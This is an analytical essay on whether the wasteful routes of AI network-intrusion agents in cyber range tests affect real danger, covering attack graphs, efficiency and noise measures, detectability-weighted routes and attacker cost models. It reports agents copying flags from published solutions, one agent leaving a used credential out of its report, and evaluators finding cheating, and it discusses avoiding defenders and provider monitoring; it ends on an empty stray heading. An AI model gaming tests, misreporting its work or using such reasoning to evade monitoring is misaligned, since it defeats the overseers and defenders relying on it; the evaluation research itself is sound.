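# Whether the path efficiency of AI intrusion agents matters for real-world danger

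## How AI agents are tested at breaking into networks

An AI intrusion agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to try to break into a computer network and reach a set goal, such as copying a database or taking control of every machine. AI companies, government institutes and university groups run these agents against simulated networks to learn how much harm a model could do, whether a criminal directs it or it acts without permission. The agents often take indirect routes, spending effort on machines with no usable weakness and following leads that don't help them reach the goal. Whether this inefficiency makes a model less dangerous outside the test is disputed, and the answer depends in large part on what the test network contained.

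### One run in outline

The language model only produces text. Software around it carries out each instruction on a computer that the testers control and returns the output. The model then writes the next instruction. A run is one attempt at a goal and lasts until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up its budget.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports a run that passes through all the usual stages. The researchers built a test network modelled on the 2017 breach at Equifax, the American credit bureau. In the real breach, intruders entered through two public web servers with a flaw disclosed two months earlier. On one server they found login details in plain text, which let them into the database servers, and they copied personal data out of 48 databases. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 attack the replica. The model chose each task, and components the researchers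 had written beforehand carried it out.

The agent began outside the network with a range of addresses and an instruction to bring data out. It scanned the network and found the two web servers and their flaws. It took over one of them but could not reach anything else in the network from there. It then took over the other, searched it and found the plain-text logins. For each of the 48 databases, it used these logins to get in (a step called lateral movement), copied the data to a web server and then copied it to the attacker's own machine.

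Tests begin at different stages of an attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the ranges at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assume the intruder already has a way in, because there are many ways to get one. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only the address of an entry machine, which it must first break into. Easier versions of the same tests add a map of the network, and then a list of its weaknesses.

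### What a cyber range records, and what it usually lacks

A cyber range is a simulated network built for attack exercises or tests. According to *ARCeR* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines one as an interactive copy of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Most ranges exist to train people, and evaluators of AI models started using them fairly late.

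Before that they relied mainly on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find a secret string on a vulnerable server. These are easy to mark because the string is either right or wrong. But according to Ghanem, the typical challenge runs only on Linux, on a handful of machines that can all reach one another, with few false leads and little need to explore. AISI therefore began to build networks of full virtual machines, with firewalls between the parts, several operating systems, and clues on one machine that are useful only on another. One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the work would take a human expert about 20 hours.

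Liu and colleagues built eight ranges with 156 machines in total. Only 43 belong to the intended chains of attack, and the other 113 are decoys. The high proportion of decoys is deliberate, because in a real company most of the machines an intruder discovers are of no immediate use.

Liu and colleagues' software records every exchange with the model, the sequence of actions, the number of tokens (the fragments of text by which model use is billed) and whether the run ended in success, a timeout, an exhausted step budget or a technical fault. The researchers allow 500 steps and two hours for attacks inside a network. To score progress, the software checks each machine for marker files, including some that only an administrator can reach, which show whether the agent gained partial or full control. AISI plots the number of steps completed against the tokens spent, up to 100 million tokens per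 run. An evaluator can use such records to work out how far an agent got, how long it took and what it cost. It is harder to work out what a defender would have noticed, because that also requires sensors inside the range.

Many ranges have no sensors to detect an attacker, or have nobody monitoring them. AISI wrote in April 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. Singer and colleagues likewise left detection and blocking out of their design, as had earlier studies of language-model attackers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional range as static, with idle machines and no changes except those the attacker makes.

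Test networks usually have no users either. When an audience member asked Ghanem about tricking staff into giving up their credentials, he said AISI did not currently evaluate that. Without staff, there is also no ordinary activity for an intruder to hide in or stand out from, unless the builders generate artificial traffic.

Ghanem suggests that one practical reason for these gaps is that the people with the skills to build a realistic range are busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing. The gaps have begun to close. Some of Liu and colleagues' ranges contain antivirus software, machines that restart during the attack, and a second AI agent that defends the network and reacts to repeated failed logins or heavy scanning. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that sell cyber ranges or security agents, added defending agents to existing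 ranges. AISI has said it is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

### Attack graphs

To identify a detour, an evaluator needs to know the routes an agent could have taken. An attack graph shows these routes through a network. Its nodes are states of access, and its edges are the steps from one state to the next. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) formally defines an attack graph as G = (S, →, S₀, Sₛ), where S is the set of states, → specifies which states can follow which, S₀ is the set of states in which an intruder can begin, and Sₛ is the set of states in which the intruder has succeeded. An attack is any sequence of states that begins in S₀ and ends in Sₛ, with each step allowed by →.

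Much simplified, the Equifax replica is a graph of six circles joined by arrows. From "outside the network", one arrow leads to "controls web server A" and another to "controls web server B". No arrow leaves A. From B, arrows lead in sequence to "holds the database logins", "inside a database" and "data outside the network". The agent's route is the chain of arrows that took it to its goal, here the four that go through B. In the run that Singer and colleagues describe, the agent also followed the arrow to A, but that arrow is not part of its route.

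*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) explains that analysts can attach weights to the edges, such as a probability or a length of time, and search for the shortest path. Which path is shortest depends on the weights, since a path with few steps can be slow if one step is a long password search.

Singer and colleagues used attack graphs to mark their agents' work. For each of ten test networks they wrote a reference solution, then went through the logs by hand and sorted the commands into those the attack required and those it did not. For the strongest of the older systems they tested, between 47 and 90 per cent of the commands were irrelevant, depending on the model and the network. (That system mostly failed to reach its goals, so the figure does not describe successful attacks.)

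An agent starts without such a map, and anyone who has to discover a network from inside must do some exploring. The map also shows only what its makers knew, so it would omit any route through a flaw they were unaware of. Liu and colleagues' agents found exploitable flaws in web applications that the researchers had not listed, including a previously unreported one in a popular image-generation program.

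### Hardened and defended targets

Descriptions of test results often fail to distinguish hardened targets from defended ones. A hardened target is a network patched and configured to resist attack, with up-to-date software, strong passwords, and machines that can reach only what they need to. A defended target is a network watched by people or systems that respond during an attack. A company may patch everything but leave its alerts unread, or it may run old, vulnerable machines that a good security team monitors. Hardening makes it difficult for an agent to find any way through the network. If the network is defended, the agent must also finish before the defenders stop it.

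Endpoint protection is software on each computer that looks for malicious programs and behaviour, and blocks them or raises an alert. A security operations centre is the team that watches the alerts from across an organisation, decides which are real, and acts, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network or cancelling a stolen password. The division of work between the two is changing. Prinos and Brush (2026), who work for a company that sells automated attack testing, report that the leading endpoint products now contain AI components that make decisions their operators used to make through fixed rules.

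Endpoint protection can harden a network or alert defenders to an intruder, and it matters which of these a range tests. In some of Liu and colleagues' runs, antivirus software deleted a malicious file, and the agent altered the file and regained its foothold. The antivirus served only as hardening there. In a company with a working security operations centre, the first deletion could also have prompted someone to inspect the machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' defending agents close weaknesses and also watch for the intruder and respond, so a fall in the attacker's success does not by itself show which of the two caused it.

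AISI's ranges so far have been neither hardened nor defended. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes them as small enterprise networks that the intruder already has access to. When Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, but said it was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

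### What a threshold verdict is for

Test results inform decisions about whether and how to release a model. A threshold verdict is a developer's or evaluator's judgement of whether a model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability. The level is set in advance so that the consequences are also decided in advance, at least in outline.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release and tight security during development. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what those safeguards are. The framework addresses harms on the scale of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal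 advisory group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

OpenAI first used the Critical level, the highest, in 2026. In early August it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company therefore slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the accompanying protections: training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, monitoring that can stop it in the middle of a task, and limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. On 3 September the company released the model broadly with these protections,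 according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

If evaluators underestimate how dangerous a model is, it is released with weak protection, and if they overestimate the danger, its safeguards hinder people doing legitimate work, including defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop harmless tasks.

### Two views of a wasteful route

On one view, it doesn't matter if an agent takes hundreds of unnecessary actions on a range, as long as it reaches its goal. An agent does not get tired or discouraged, and a dead end uses up some minutes and tokens. The agent in the Equifax replica wasted effort on a useless server and still got the data out. Across all of Singer and colleagues' tests, the successful attacks with their system took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. (They built the system to make security testing cheaper and do not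 themselves conclude that detours are unimportant.) At such prices an attacker can start many runs, against one network or hundreds, and needs only one to succeed. Many networks also have nobody reading the logs, so the extra actions may go unnoticed. An evaluator who takes this view will measure how often the agent succeeds and what each success costs, and will treat the elegance of the route as a human standard that has no effect on the damage.

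The opposing view is that wasted actions expose an intruder. Every scan, failed login and probe of a decoy can leave noise, meaning traces that a defender could observe, whether or not anyone does. More actions leave more traces, and a longer attack gives the defender more time to find them. Once defenders detect an intruder, they can remove its access, and a second attempt, even if it takes little effort, then faces defenders who are on alert. Current agents also seem careless. *StealthBench* (2026) reports that they regularly break the ordinary rules of stealth even when explicitly told to follow them, and Liu and colleagues' agents repeatedly set off honeypots, services planted to attract intruders. An evaluator who takes this view will give less weight to a success on an unmonitored range and want to see the run repeated with someone monitoring it. Ghanem said that an agent's ability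 to get past a monitoring system was "probably the first thing that I want to check".

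## What path efficiency measures and what it leaves out

One side of this dispute uses "inefficiency" mainly to mean wasted money and time, while the other uses it to mean traces that a defender could find. Path efficiency is a general term for how little an agent does beyond what its goal required, and an evaluator must choose a specific measure to put a number on it. Five measures are relevant to the dispute.

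### Five measures and how to compute them

The route-length ratio is the number of actions the agent took, N, divided by the number of actions on the shortest route, L:

route-length ratio = N / L

The evaluator counts the agent's actions (N) in the log and uses the attack graph to find the fewest needed (L). An agent that takes 40 actions where 10 would have been enough has a ratio N/L of 4.

The ratio depends on what counts as an action, and N and L have to use the same unit. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) counts rounds, each of which covers assembling the context, generating an action and recording the result. Other researchers count commands, although one command line can contain many operations. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests how well agents install research software, Grok-4.20 averaged 10.4 commands per task, containing 115.3 separate operations.

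Failed runs also distort the count. *Staying on the Attack Path* treats fewer rounds as a sign of focus even when the agent failed, but an agent that gives up after five actions also has a low count. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) warns about this and interprets step counts together with results. Computing the ratio only for runs that reached the goal is safest.

The share of wasted actions is the number of wasted actions, w, divided by all actions:

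share of wasted actions = w / N

An action is wasted if it neither advanced the route nor gave the agent information it needed. Classifying actions this way takes judgement, and Singer and colleagues did it by hand. Others use rules that are quicker to apply. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) uses a strict count of tasks the agent repeated with the same objective and a loose count of every return to something it had already examined. Human reviewers judge the cases in between. In *ATOBench* (2026), the agent's instructions define a stall as several actions that produce no new route, new finding, rejected hypothesis or change in confidence. For coding agents, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) counts the "unproductive tail", which is every action after the agent's last productive one.

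The choice of rule can greatly change the result. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) counted only repeated observations, and none of its six models exceeded 5 per cent. Singer and colleagues checked whether the attack required each command and found far higher shares. The two teams tested different systems, but the definitions probably account for much of the gap, since an action can be useless without repeating an earlier observation.

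Spending on a run is the number of tokens multiplied by their price, plus any charges for paid tools. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, take the token cost from the test software's records or reconstruct it from token counts. They leave out servers, storage and staff time. To compare agents that sometimes fail, an evaluator needs the cost per success:

cost per success = spending on all runs / number of successful runs

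The UK AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. If every attempt cost the same, the cost per success, counting failed attempts, was about 3.3 times the cost of one attempt.

Time to goal is the clock time from the start of the run to success. It includes both the time the model spends reasoning and the time commands take to run, which some logs record separately. It leaves out anything the agent does after reaching the goal, although that still adds to spending.

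Noise is the sum of the traces that all of the agent's actions leave in the network:

noise = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N

Here d₁ is the trace left by the first action, d₂ the trace left by the second, and so on to the last. An evaluator can't calculate this from the agent's log alone. If the range has sensors, the evaluator can count the events they recorded. Otherwise, someone has to assign a value to each kind of action or have a language model judge the whole run. *StealthBench* uses a language model judge and leaves comparison with real detection tools to future work.

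### An example network with two routes

An AI agent might have two routes to copying a customer database from a small company's network. Route A takes three actions, each of which forces something open and leaves an obvious trace. Route B takes nine actions, each of which looks like an employee's ordinary use of a valid login.

Three agents reach the database. The direct agent takes route A and does nothing else. The quiet agent takes route B and does nothing else. The wandering agent also takes route B, but performs 60 extra actions along the way. The shortest route has three actions, so L is 3 and the ratios are:

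- direct agent: 3 / 3 = 1
- quiet agent: 9 / 3 = 3
- wandering agent: (9 + 60) / 3 = 23

All three agents copy the same database. If nobody monitors the network, they do the same damage, and the wandering agent's ratio of 23 represents some extra tokens and minutes. If somebody does monitor it, the direct agent has a perfect ratio and has left nothing but loud traces. The quiet agent's ratio is three times as high, and it may have chosen the longer route precisely because it was quiet. It may also have overlooked route A altogether, and the ratio would be 3 in either case. (How likely defenders are to catch each agent depends on the defenders as well as the route.)

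The ratio can also change while the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the company patches the weakness that made route A possible. The shortest route is now B, so L rises to 9 and the wandering agent's ratio falls from 23 to 7.7. The agent looks more efficient after the patch, although it performs the same 69 actions.

### How the measures come apart

Five measures make ten pairs. In each pair, one measure can change while the other stays the same.

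| What changes | What stays the same | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Route-length ratio | Share of wasted actions | An agent takes route B instead of route A and wastes nothing on either |
| Route-length ratio | Spending | An agent takes twice as many actions with a model that costs half as much per action |
| Route-length ratio | Time to goal | An agent divides extra work among several copies that act at the same time |
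| Route-length ratio | Noise | The extra actions examine files that the agent has already copied to its own machine |
| Share of wasted actions | Spending | Two agents take 69 actions at the same price, but one learns more from its detours |
| Share of wasted actions | Time to goal | An agent makes useless checks while it waits for a long password search to finish |
| Noise | Share of wasted actions | An agent wastes ten actions on failed logins instead of on rereading its own notes |
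| Spending | Time to goal | The provider halves the price of the model |
| Spending | Noise | The model writes twice as much reasoning between the same commands |
| Time to goal | Noise | The network is slow, so the same actions take longer |

Kassianik and colleagues ran models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2 per cent of them with an average of 23.8 tool calls per attempt. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1 per cent with 95.9 calls when the researchers replayed its runs and cut each one off at 80 cents. DeepSeek took about four times as many actions to get nearly the same score, but each solved challenge cost $1.03, compared with $3.18 for Claude. An evaluator who estimated expense from the number of actions would have wrongly concluded that Claude was cheaper.

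Rani and colleagues placed 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and let the agents choose which to attack. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3.5 each submitted five correct flags. Qwen averaged 346 rounds to Sonnet's 114, but it took only 5 per cent longer and cost $2.05 on average, against $5.10 for Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2 each submitted seven correct flags. GPT needed nearly six times as many rounds as Opus and took twice as long, but was about a fifth cheaper. Opus used the fewest rounds of any model but had the highest rate of repeated observations. Neither team measured noise, so these results don't show which agent a defender would have noticed most easily.

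*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends that evaluators report at least the total runtime and cost of each run, because agents with similar results can have very different operating costs. This is sensible for someone choosing a tool for authorised testing. But it covers only two of the five measures and omits the one that the case against wasteful agents depends on.

### Exploration and waste

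Much of an agent's exploration will seem unnecessary to anyone who already has a map of the network. Suppose ten machines look alike from outside and only one has a usable weakness. The shortest route tests only that machine. An agent with nothing to guide it will test 5.5 machines on average, including the one that works, even if it never repeats a test and stops as soon as it succeeds. Its average ratio for this stage is therefore 5.5.

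The failed tests are useful because each rules out a machine, which is information the agent needed. Testing the same machine again would be wasteful unless the agent had reason to expect a different result. Suppose 20 of the wandering agent's 60 extra actions gave it information it needed. It then wasted 40 of its 69 actions, or 58 per cent. An evaluator who counted every action off the route as waste would put the figure at 87 per cent.

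An intruder cannot identify the shortest route until it has finished exploring the network. When the wandering agent starts, it does not know whether route A exists or whether a promising lead will end after two steps. Following a lead that failed may still have been the best choice given the information available, so a fair assessment would have to reconstruct what the agent knew at each point.

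Even afterwards, the map may be incomplete or open to dispute. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares attack graphs of the same exercises drawn by human experts and language models. Some graphs include trial-and-error steps that others leave out, which would change the ratio's denominator. Agents also find routes that a test's builders did not plan. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar audited runs against 54 test websites for ProjectDiscovery, a security-tools company. Half of the successful runs left the intended path, and 27 per cent of them used a different exploit from the one the challenge was built around. If an unplanned route is shorter than the shortest one on the map, the ratio falls below 1.

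Too little exploration can also make a run fail. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed runs by five systems that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. It attributed 16 per cent of the failures to premature commitment, in which the agent pursued one path without exploring enough and missed an easier one. Another 12 per cent came from the opposite error, reconnaissance that never turned into an attack. In a further 18 per cent, the agent lost track of what it had found, such as login details, and sometimes had to discover it again, which is clearly wasted effort.

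According to Deng and colleagues, these failures all happen because the agents cannot estimate how hard a task is. At the start of a path, an agent cannot tell whether the path will take 3 steps or 30. When the researchers added a mechanism for estimating difficulty, the rate of failures from poor planning and lost information fell from 58 to 27 per cent. This suggests that a better agent would divide its exploration differently, but not necessarily explore less.

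Backtracking can be a good sign. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, interprets a higher rate of backtracking as evidence that an agent can abandon a failing approach before it gets stuck. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that gathering information early reduced later exploration and penalties in a simulated environment with hidden hazards, though the environment was unrelated to intrusion. Early actions that look indirect may therefore shorten a run.

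Koyalwar's runs provide some evidence on the other side. Most successes began with the model guessing the exact weakness to test, which was cheaper and faster than exploring the site systematically. In the 54 failures Koyalwar read, only one agent failed to find the weakness, and 46 attacked the right one but could not finish. But each target was a single website. Recognising a familiar kind of flaw on one site is easier than finding the right machine among dozens, so the advantage of guessing may not carry over to a company network. Some runs also wasted requests. One agent read the correct hostname in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one.

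### Routes weighted by detectability

The shortest route is only one possible standard of comparison. An analyst can also weight each edge of an attack graph by how easily a defender would detect that step. The best route is then the one with the lowest total weight, even if it has more steps.

*Thinking in Graphs* (Dos Santos, 2026) describes penetration-testing agents that keep their findings in a graph database instead of relying on the language model to remember them. An agent queries the database to see which steps a finding makes possible. One query finds the least detectable chain of steps. Each step has a score of 1, 3 or 6 for low, medium or high detectability, and a standard shortest-path algorithm returns the chain with the lowest total.

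Dos Santos tried this on an invented network with two groups of company accounts that trusted each other. The query returned a chain of six attack steps, with a running total weight of 0, 1, 4, 7, 13 and 16. The largest increase, 6, came at the fifth step, the theft of credentials from a central account server. But the graph contained only those six attack steps and the five links that put them in order, so the algorithm had no other route to choose from. The example shows how the calculation works, but not whether an agent could use it to find a quieter way through a network.

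Dos Santos also assigned the weights rather than measuring them. Dos Santos wrote the graph by hand, no agent attacked a live network, and no sensors recorded which alerts the steps would have set off. Dos Santos describes the figures as illustrative measurements from a single run and calls the paper's separate severity weights a policy choice.

In the example network, the comparison depends heavily on the noise scores chosen. If a loud action scores 6 and a quiet one scores 1, the direct agent's total is 18 and the quiet agent's is 9, so the longer route is half as noisy. But if someone rates the actions on route A as medium, at 3 each, both routes total 9. Route B is quieter only if a loud action counts for more than three quiet ones, and no one can determine that from the agent's log.

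The wandering agent's total depends on what its 60 extra actions were:

- If they all took place on the attacker's own machine, they left no traces in the network, and the total is 9.
- If they were all quiet actions in the network, the total is 69.
- If they were all loud, the total is 369.

The route-length ratio is 23 in every case. With the same noise values, the wandering agent is quieter than the direct agent as long as its detours add less than 9 to its total noise. For example, it could take 52 of its extra actions on its own machine and 8 quiet ones in the network and still make less noise than the direct agent, which has a perfect ratio.

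Adding up fixed weights for each action simplifies how monitoring works. A monitoring system may ignore one failed login and raise an alert at the twentieth, or it may record the same harmless event a thousand times without anyone looking. The sum cannot represent either pattern, but it does separate the number of actions from the traces they leave, which the route-length ratio cannot do.

### What the traces of successful runs add

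Most capture-the-flag tests score only whether the agent submitted the right flag. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the step-by-step logs, or traces, of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges. They used language models to label each step with its phase of the attack, from reconnaissance to what follows a break-in, and to judge whether the agent had really attacked the target before the flag appeared. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 and agreed with 93.5 per cent of the verdicts that an exploit was genuine and 86.7 per cent of the verdicts that the agent had not demonstrated one.

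Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 72.9 per cent followed an attack that the researchers could see in the trace. Another 10.9 per cent came from reasoning that humans verified, and the remaining 16.2 per cent had neither kind of support. Most of the unsupported flags were exposed somewhere the agent could read them. In one run the agent could not reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag. Ordinary scoring gives full credit for this flag, even though the run contains no intrusion whose efficiency could be measured.

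A short run may therefore reflect a badly built challenge more than a skilful agent. Koyalwar found six challenges that returned the flag without any exploit, one of them in response to an ordinary purchase request. In another run, an attack on the site's database was working by the sixth turn, but at the eleventh the agent found an exposed credential and used that to get the flag. The agent did not mention the credential in its final report.

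Some such shortcuts are more relevant to danger than others. A password left exposed inside a company's network is as useful to a criminal as a software flaw, and an agent that finds and uses such a password has shown a relevant ability. A flag left in the testing equipment has no equivalent outside the test. A reader can tell which kind of shortcut the agent took from the trace, but not from the score or the number of steps.

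Milner and colleagues also measured how directly the agents moved through an attack. Their measure, monotonicity, is the fraction of changes between phases that go forward. Runs with a genuine exploit scored 0.80, meaning that about one change in five went backwards, and shortcut runs scored 0.50. Reconnaissance made up 52 per cent of all steps and exploitation 15 per cent, which suggests that these agents normally do a lot of looking around.

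The shape of a run depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. The association between shape and benchmark was nearly 0.3, and between shape and model about 0.1, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). If the same is true of company networks, an agent that takes a roundabout path through one network may take a fairly direct path through another, so comparing two agents' efficiency means little unless both attacked the same network.

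## The case that only success and cost matter

A company whose customer database is up for sale has lost the same records whether the intruder took 9 actions to copy them or 69. The argument that only success and cost matter starts here and has four premises:

1. The harm comes from reaching the goal.
2. Wasted actions cost an AI attacker little.
3. An attacker can repeat a failed run or try another target.
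4. Many targets have nobody watching.

If all four hold, an evaluator can judge an agent by how often it succeeds and what its runs cost, and can ignore the path it takes. The argument is convincing for networks that nobody monitors. On monitored networks, its strength depends largely on how much an attacker loses when a run fails, which evaluators cannot measure on a range without defenders.

### Harm before and after the goal

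In theft and sabotage, nearly all the harm comes from reaching the goal. Once the data has left the network, a security team that reads the logs the next morning can only deal with the consequences.

Espionage, by contrast, requires lasting access. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year must go unnoticed for that long, and a stolen password is of little use once its owner changes it. Extortion requires access for less time than espionage, but an intruder who controls every machine for an hour and then loses access may not have had time to lock any files.

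Someone defending the argument can answer that these are longer goals. If the spy wants a year of access, the evaluator should count only the runs in which the agent still has access at the end. That is fair, but the test then needs someone who can notice the intruder. On an unmonitored range, any agent that gets in will stay in, so the longer goal makes the test no harder.

Success rates can also understate harm, because they count an unfinished run as zero. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones". It finished three of its ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. An intruder that far into a real company's network might already have read confidential files or collected passwords.

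### Buying success with a larger budget

Suppose an agent's detours raise the cost of a run from $80 to $400. The extra $320 is trivial to an attacker who expects to steal valuable research or extort a large ransom.

Detours can make a run fail as well as raise its cost. An agent may use up its budget on dead ends, or lose track of a password it found hours earlier, as some of the systems that Deng and colleagues studied did. But such a failure already lowers the measured success rate, so an evaluator who also marked the agent down for its detours would count the same fault twice.

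This reply works only if the test lets the agent spend as much as a real attacker would. Under a tight cap, a wasteful agent looks harmless even if a little more money might have let it succeed. AISI's results on "The Last Ones" suggest that the cap matters a great deal. In the April tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per run. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. It expected that budgets above 100 million tokens would probably bring further gains, particularly for recent models.

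The same pattern appears in AISI's shorter, self-contained tasks, which AISI normally caps at 2.5 million tokens. Six of these tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. In a later summary, AISI concluded that raising such limits changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

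Spending more does not always make up for a less skilled model. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for attacks on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gave both versions budgets of up to 100 million tokens, so the improvement probably came from the model.

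### Cost per success when runs are independent

An attacker who can retry does not need a reliable agent. Let c be the cost of one run and p the chance that it succeeds, and suppose that no run affects the next. The attacker always pays for one run. With chance 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start. The expected number of runs, N, therefore satisfies

N = 1 + (1 − p)N

which gives N = 1/p. The expected cost per success is

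cost per success = c / p

At $400 a run and a 30 per cent chance of success, each success costs about $1,333 on average. Ten runs would cost $4,000 and give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. An agent that never failed but cost $1,500 a run would cost more per success.

Because of this formula, people who hold this view care little about path efficiency. Detours that double c raise c/p as much as halving p does, and an attacker can choose the agent with the lowest ratio. An evaluator can also calculate c/p without an attack graph and without deciding which actions were wasted.

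But ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, p. If three of the ten succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. At $400 a run, the cost per success could be anywhere from about $600 to $6,000. The count should also leave out successes that exploited a fault in the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

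### When a failed run affects the next one

Real attempts on one target are unlikely to be independent, because nobody resets a company's network between attempts the way evaluators can reset a test range.

If an agent lacks an ability that a particular network demands, its fiftieth run will probably fail for the same reason as its first. An average success rate of 30 per cent over ten networks might mean that the agent breaches every network in three attempts out of ten, or that it breaches three networks every time and the other seven never. In the second case, retrying against one of the seven only wastes money, although moving to another target could still work.

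Results from tests on a mixture of targets are often consistent with both readings. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the easy challenges were equally difficult, the average number of runs needed for a success would have fallen from about seven to fewer than two. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite, and retrying doesn't help if the chance of success is zero.

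The other reason lies with the defender. A failed run may lead someone to close the hole, cancel the stolen password or disconnect the machine the agent was using. Let d be the chance that a failure ends the campaign, meaning the whole series of attempts on one target. The attacker can succeed on the first run, with chance p. Success on the second run requires a failure that doesn't end the campaign, followed by a success, which has chance (1 − p)(1 − d)p. Each further run multiplies the chance by (1 − p)(1 − d) again. Adding up the whole series gives

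chance of eventual success = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success (p = 0.1) and failures never end the campaign (d = 0), the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If half of all failures end the campaign (d = 0.5), the chance of eventual success falls to 18 per cent.

| Chance of success per run (p) | d = 0 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
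| 0.1 | 100% | 69% | 36% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 90% | 68% | 46% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Even a small d greatly reduces the attacker's chances when the agent is unreliable. At p = 0.1, they drop below one half once more than about one failure in nine ends the campaign. At p = 0.9, failures are so rare that d hardly matters.

Here, a wasteful route can make an agent less dangerous, because noisy detours may raise d. If they do, the success rate on a range that evaluators reset after every run will overstate what the agent could do against a single company. The formula also favors the attacker because it assumes defenders act only between runs. In practice, they may interrupt a run before it finishes, which would lower p as well.

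An attacker who doesn't care which company it robs can move on to another one. Each success takes 1/p runs on average whatever the value of d, so the cost per success remains c/p. A higher d only raises the number of companies the attacker has to target. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.5, it needs an average of 5.5 targets for each success. At $400 a run, it pays an average of $4,000 per success, the same as if failures never ended a campaign. An attacker who wants the files of one particular company pays for fewer runs but has only an 18 per cent chance of getting them.

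### What the token bill leaves out

That calculation assumes that moving on is free. An attacker may lose several things when a campaign ends badly:

- The company that provides the model may close the attacker's account.
- Defenders may identify and block the servers from which the attack came.
- An exploit for a flaw that nobody else knew about may fall into the hands of the software's maker, who can then fix the flaw everywhere.
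- The attacker has to find a way into the next target, which may mean buying stolen access.

Let K be the total value of these losses each time a failure ends a campaign. A run then costs c plus, on average, d(1 − p)K, and the cost per success becomes

cost per success = (c + d(1 − p)K) / p

In the earlier example, a $400 run with a 30 per cent chance of success costs $1,333 per success. If half of all failures also ended the campaign, and each ending cost the attacker $5,000 (both figures are invented), the cost per success would rise to about $7,170. Halving the agent's token use by avoiding detours would reduce that only to $6,500. Making the agent quiet enough that only a quarter of failures ended the campaign would reduce it to $4,250. An attacker with something to lose therefore has a financial reason to care about noise, even if tokens cost almost nothing.

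When an agent runs on a model company's servers, the attacker can lose their account even if the target's owner never reads a log, because the company can inspect the agent's actions itself. A long, wandering run gives the company more to inspect. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, can stop Astra in the middle of a task.

An attacker can avoid provider monitoring by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Monitoring is therefore an obstacle mainly for attackers who want the latest abilities.

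None of this refutes the view that only success and cost matter, because someone who holds it can count lost accounts and exposed exploits as costs. But the evaluator then needs values for d and K, and neither is in the records of a range where nothing can end a campaign.

### Zero Energy

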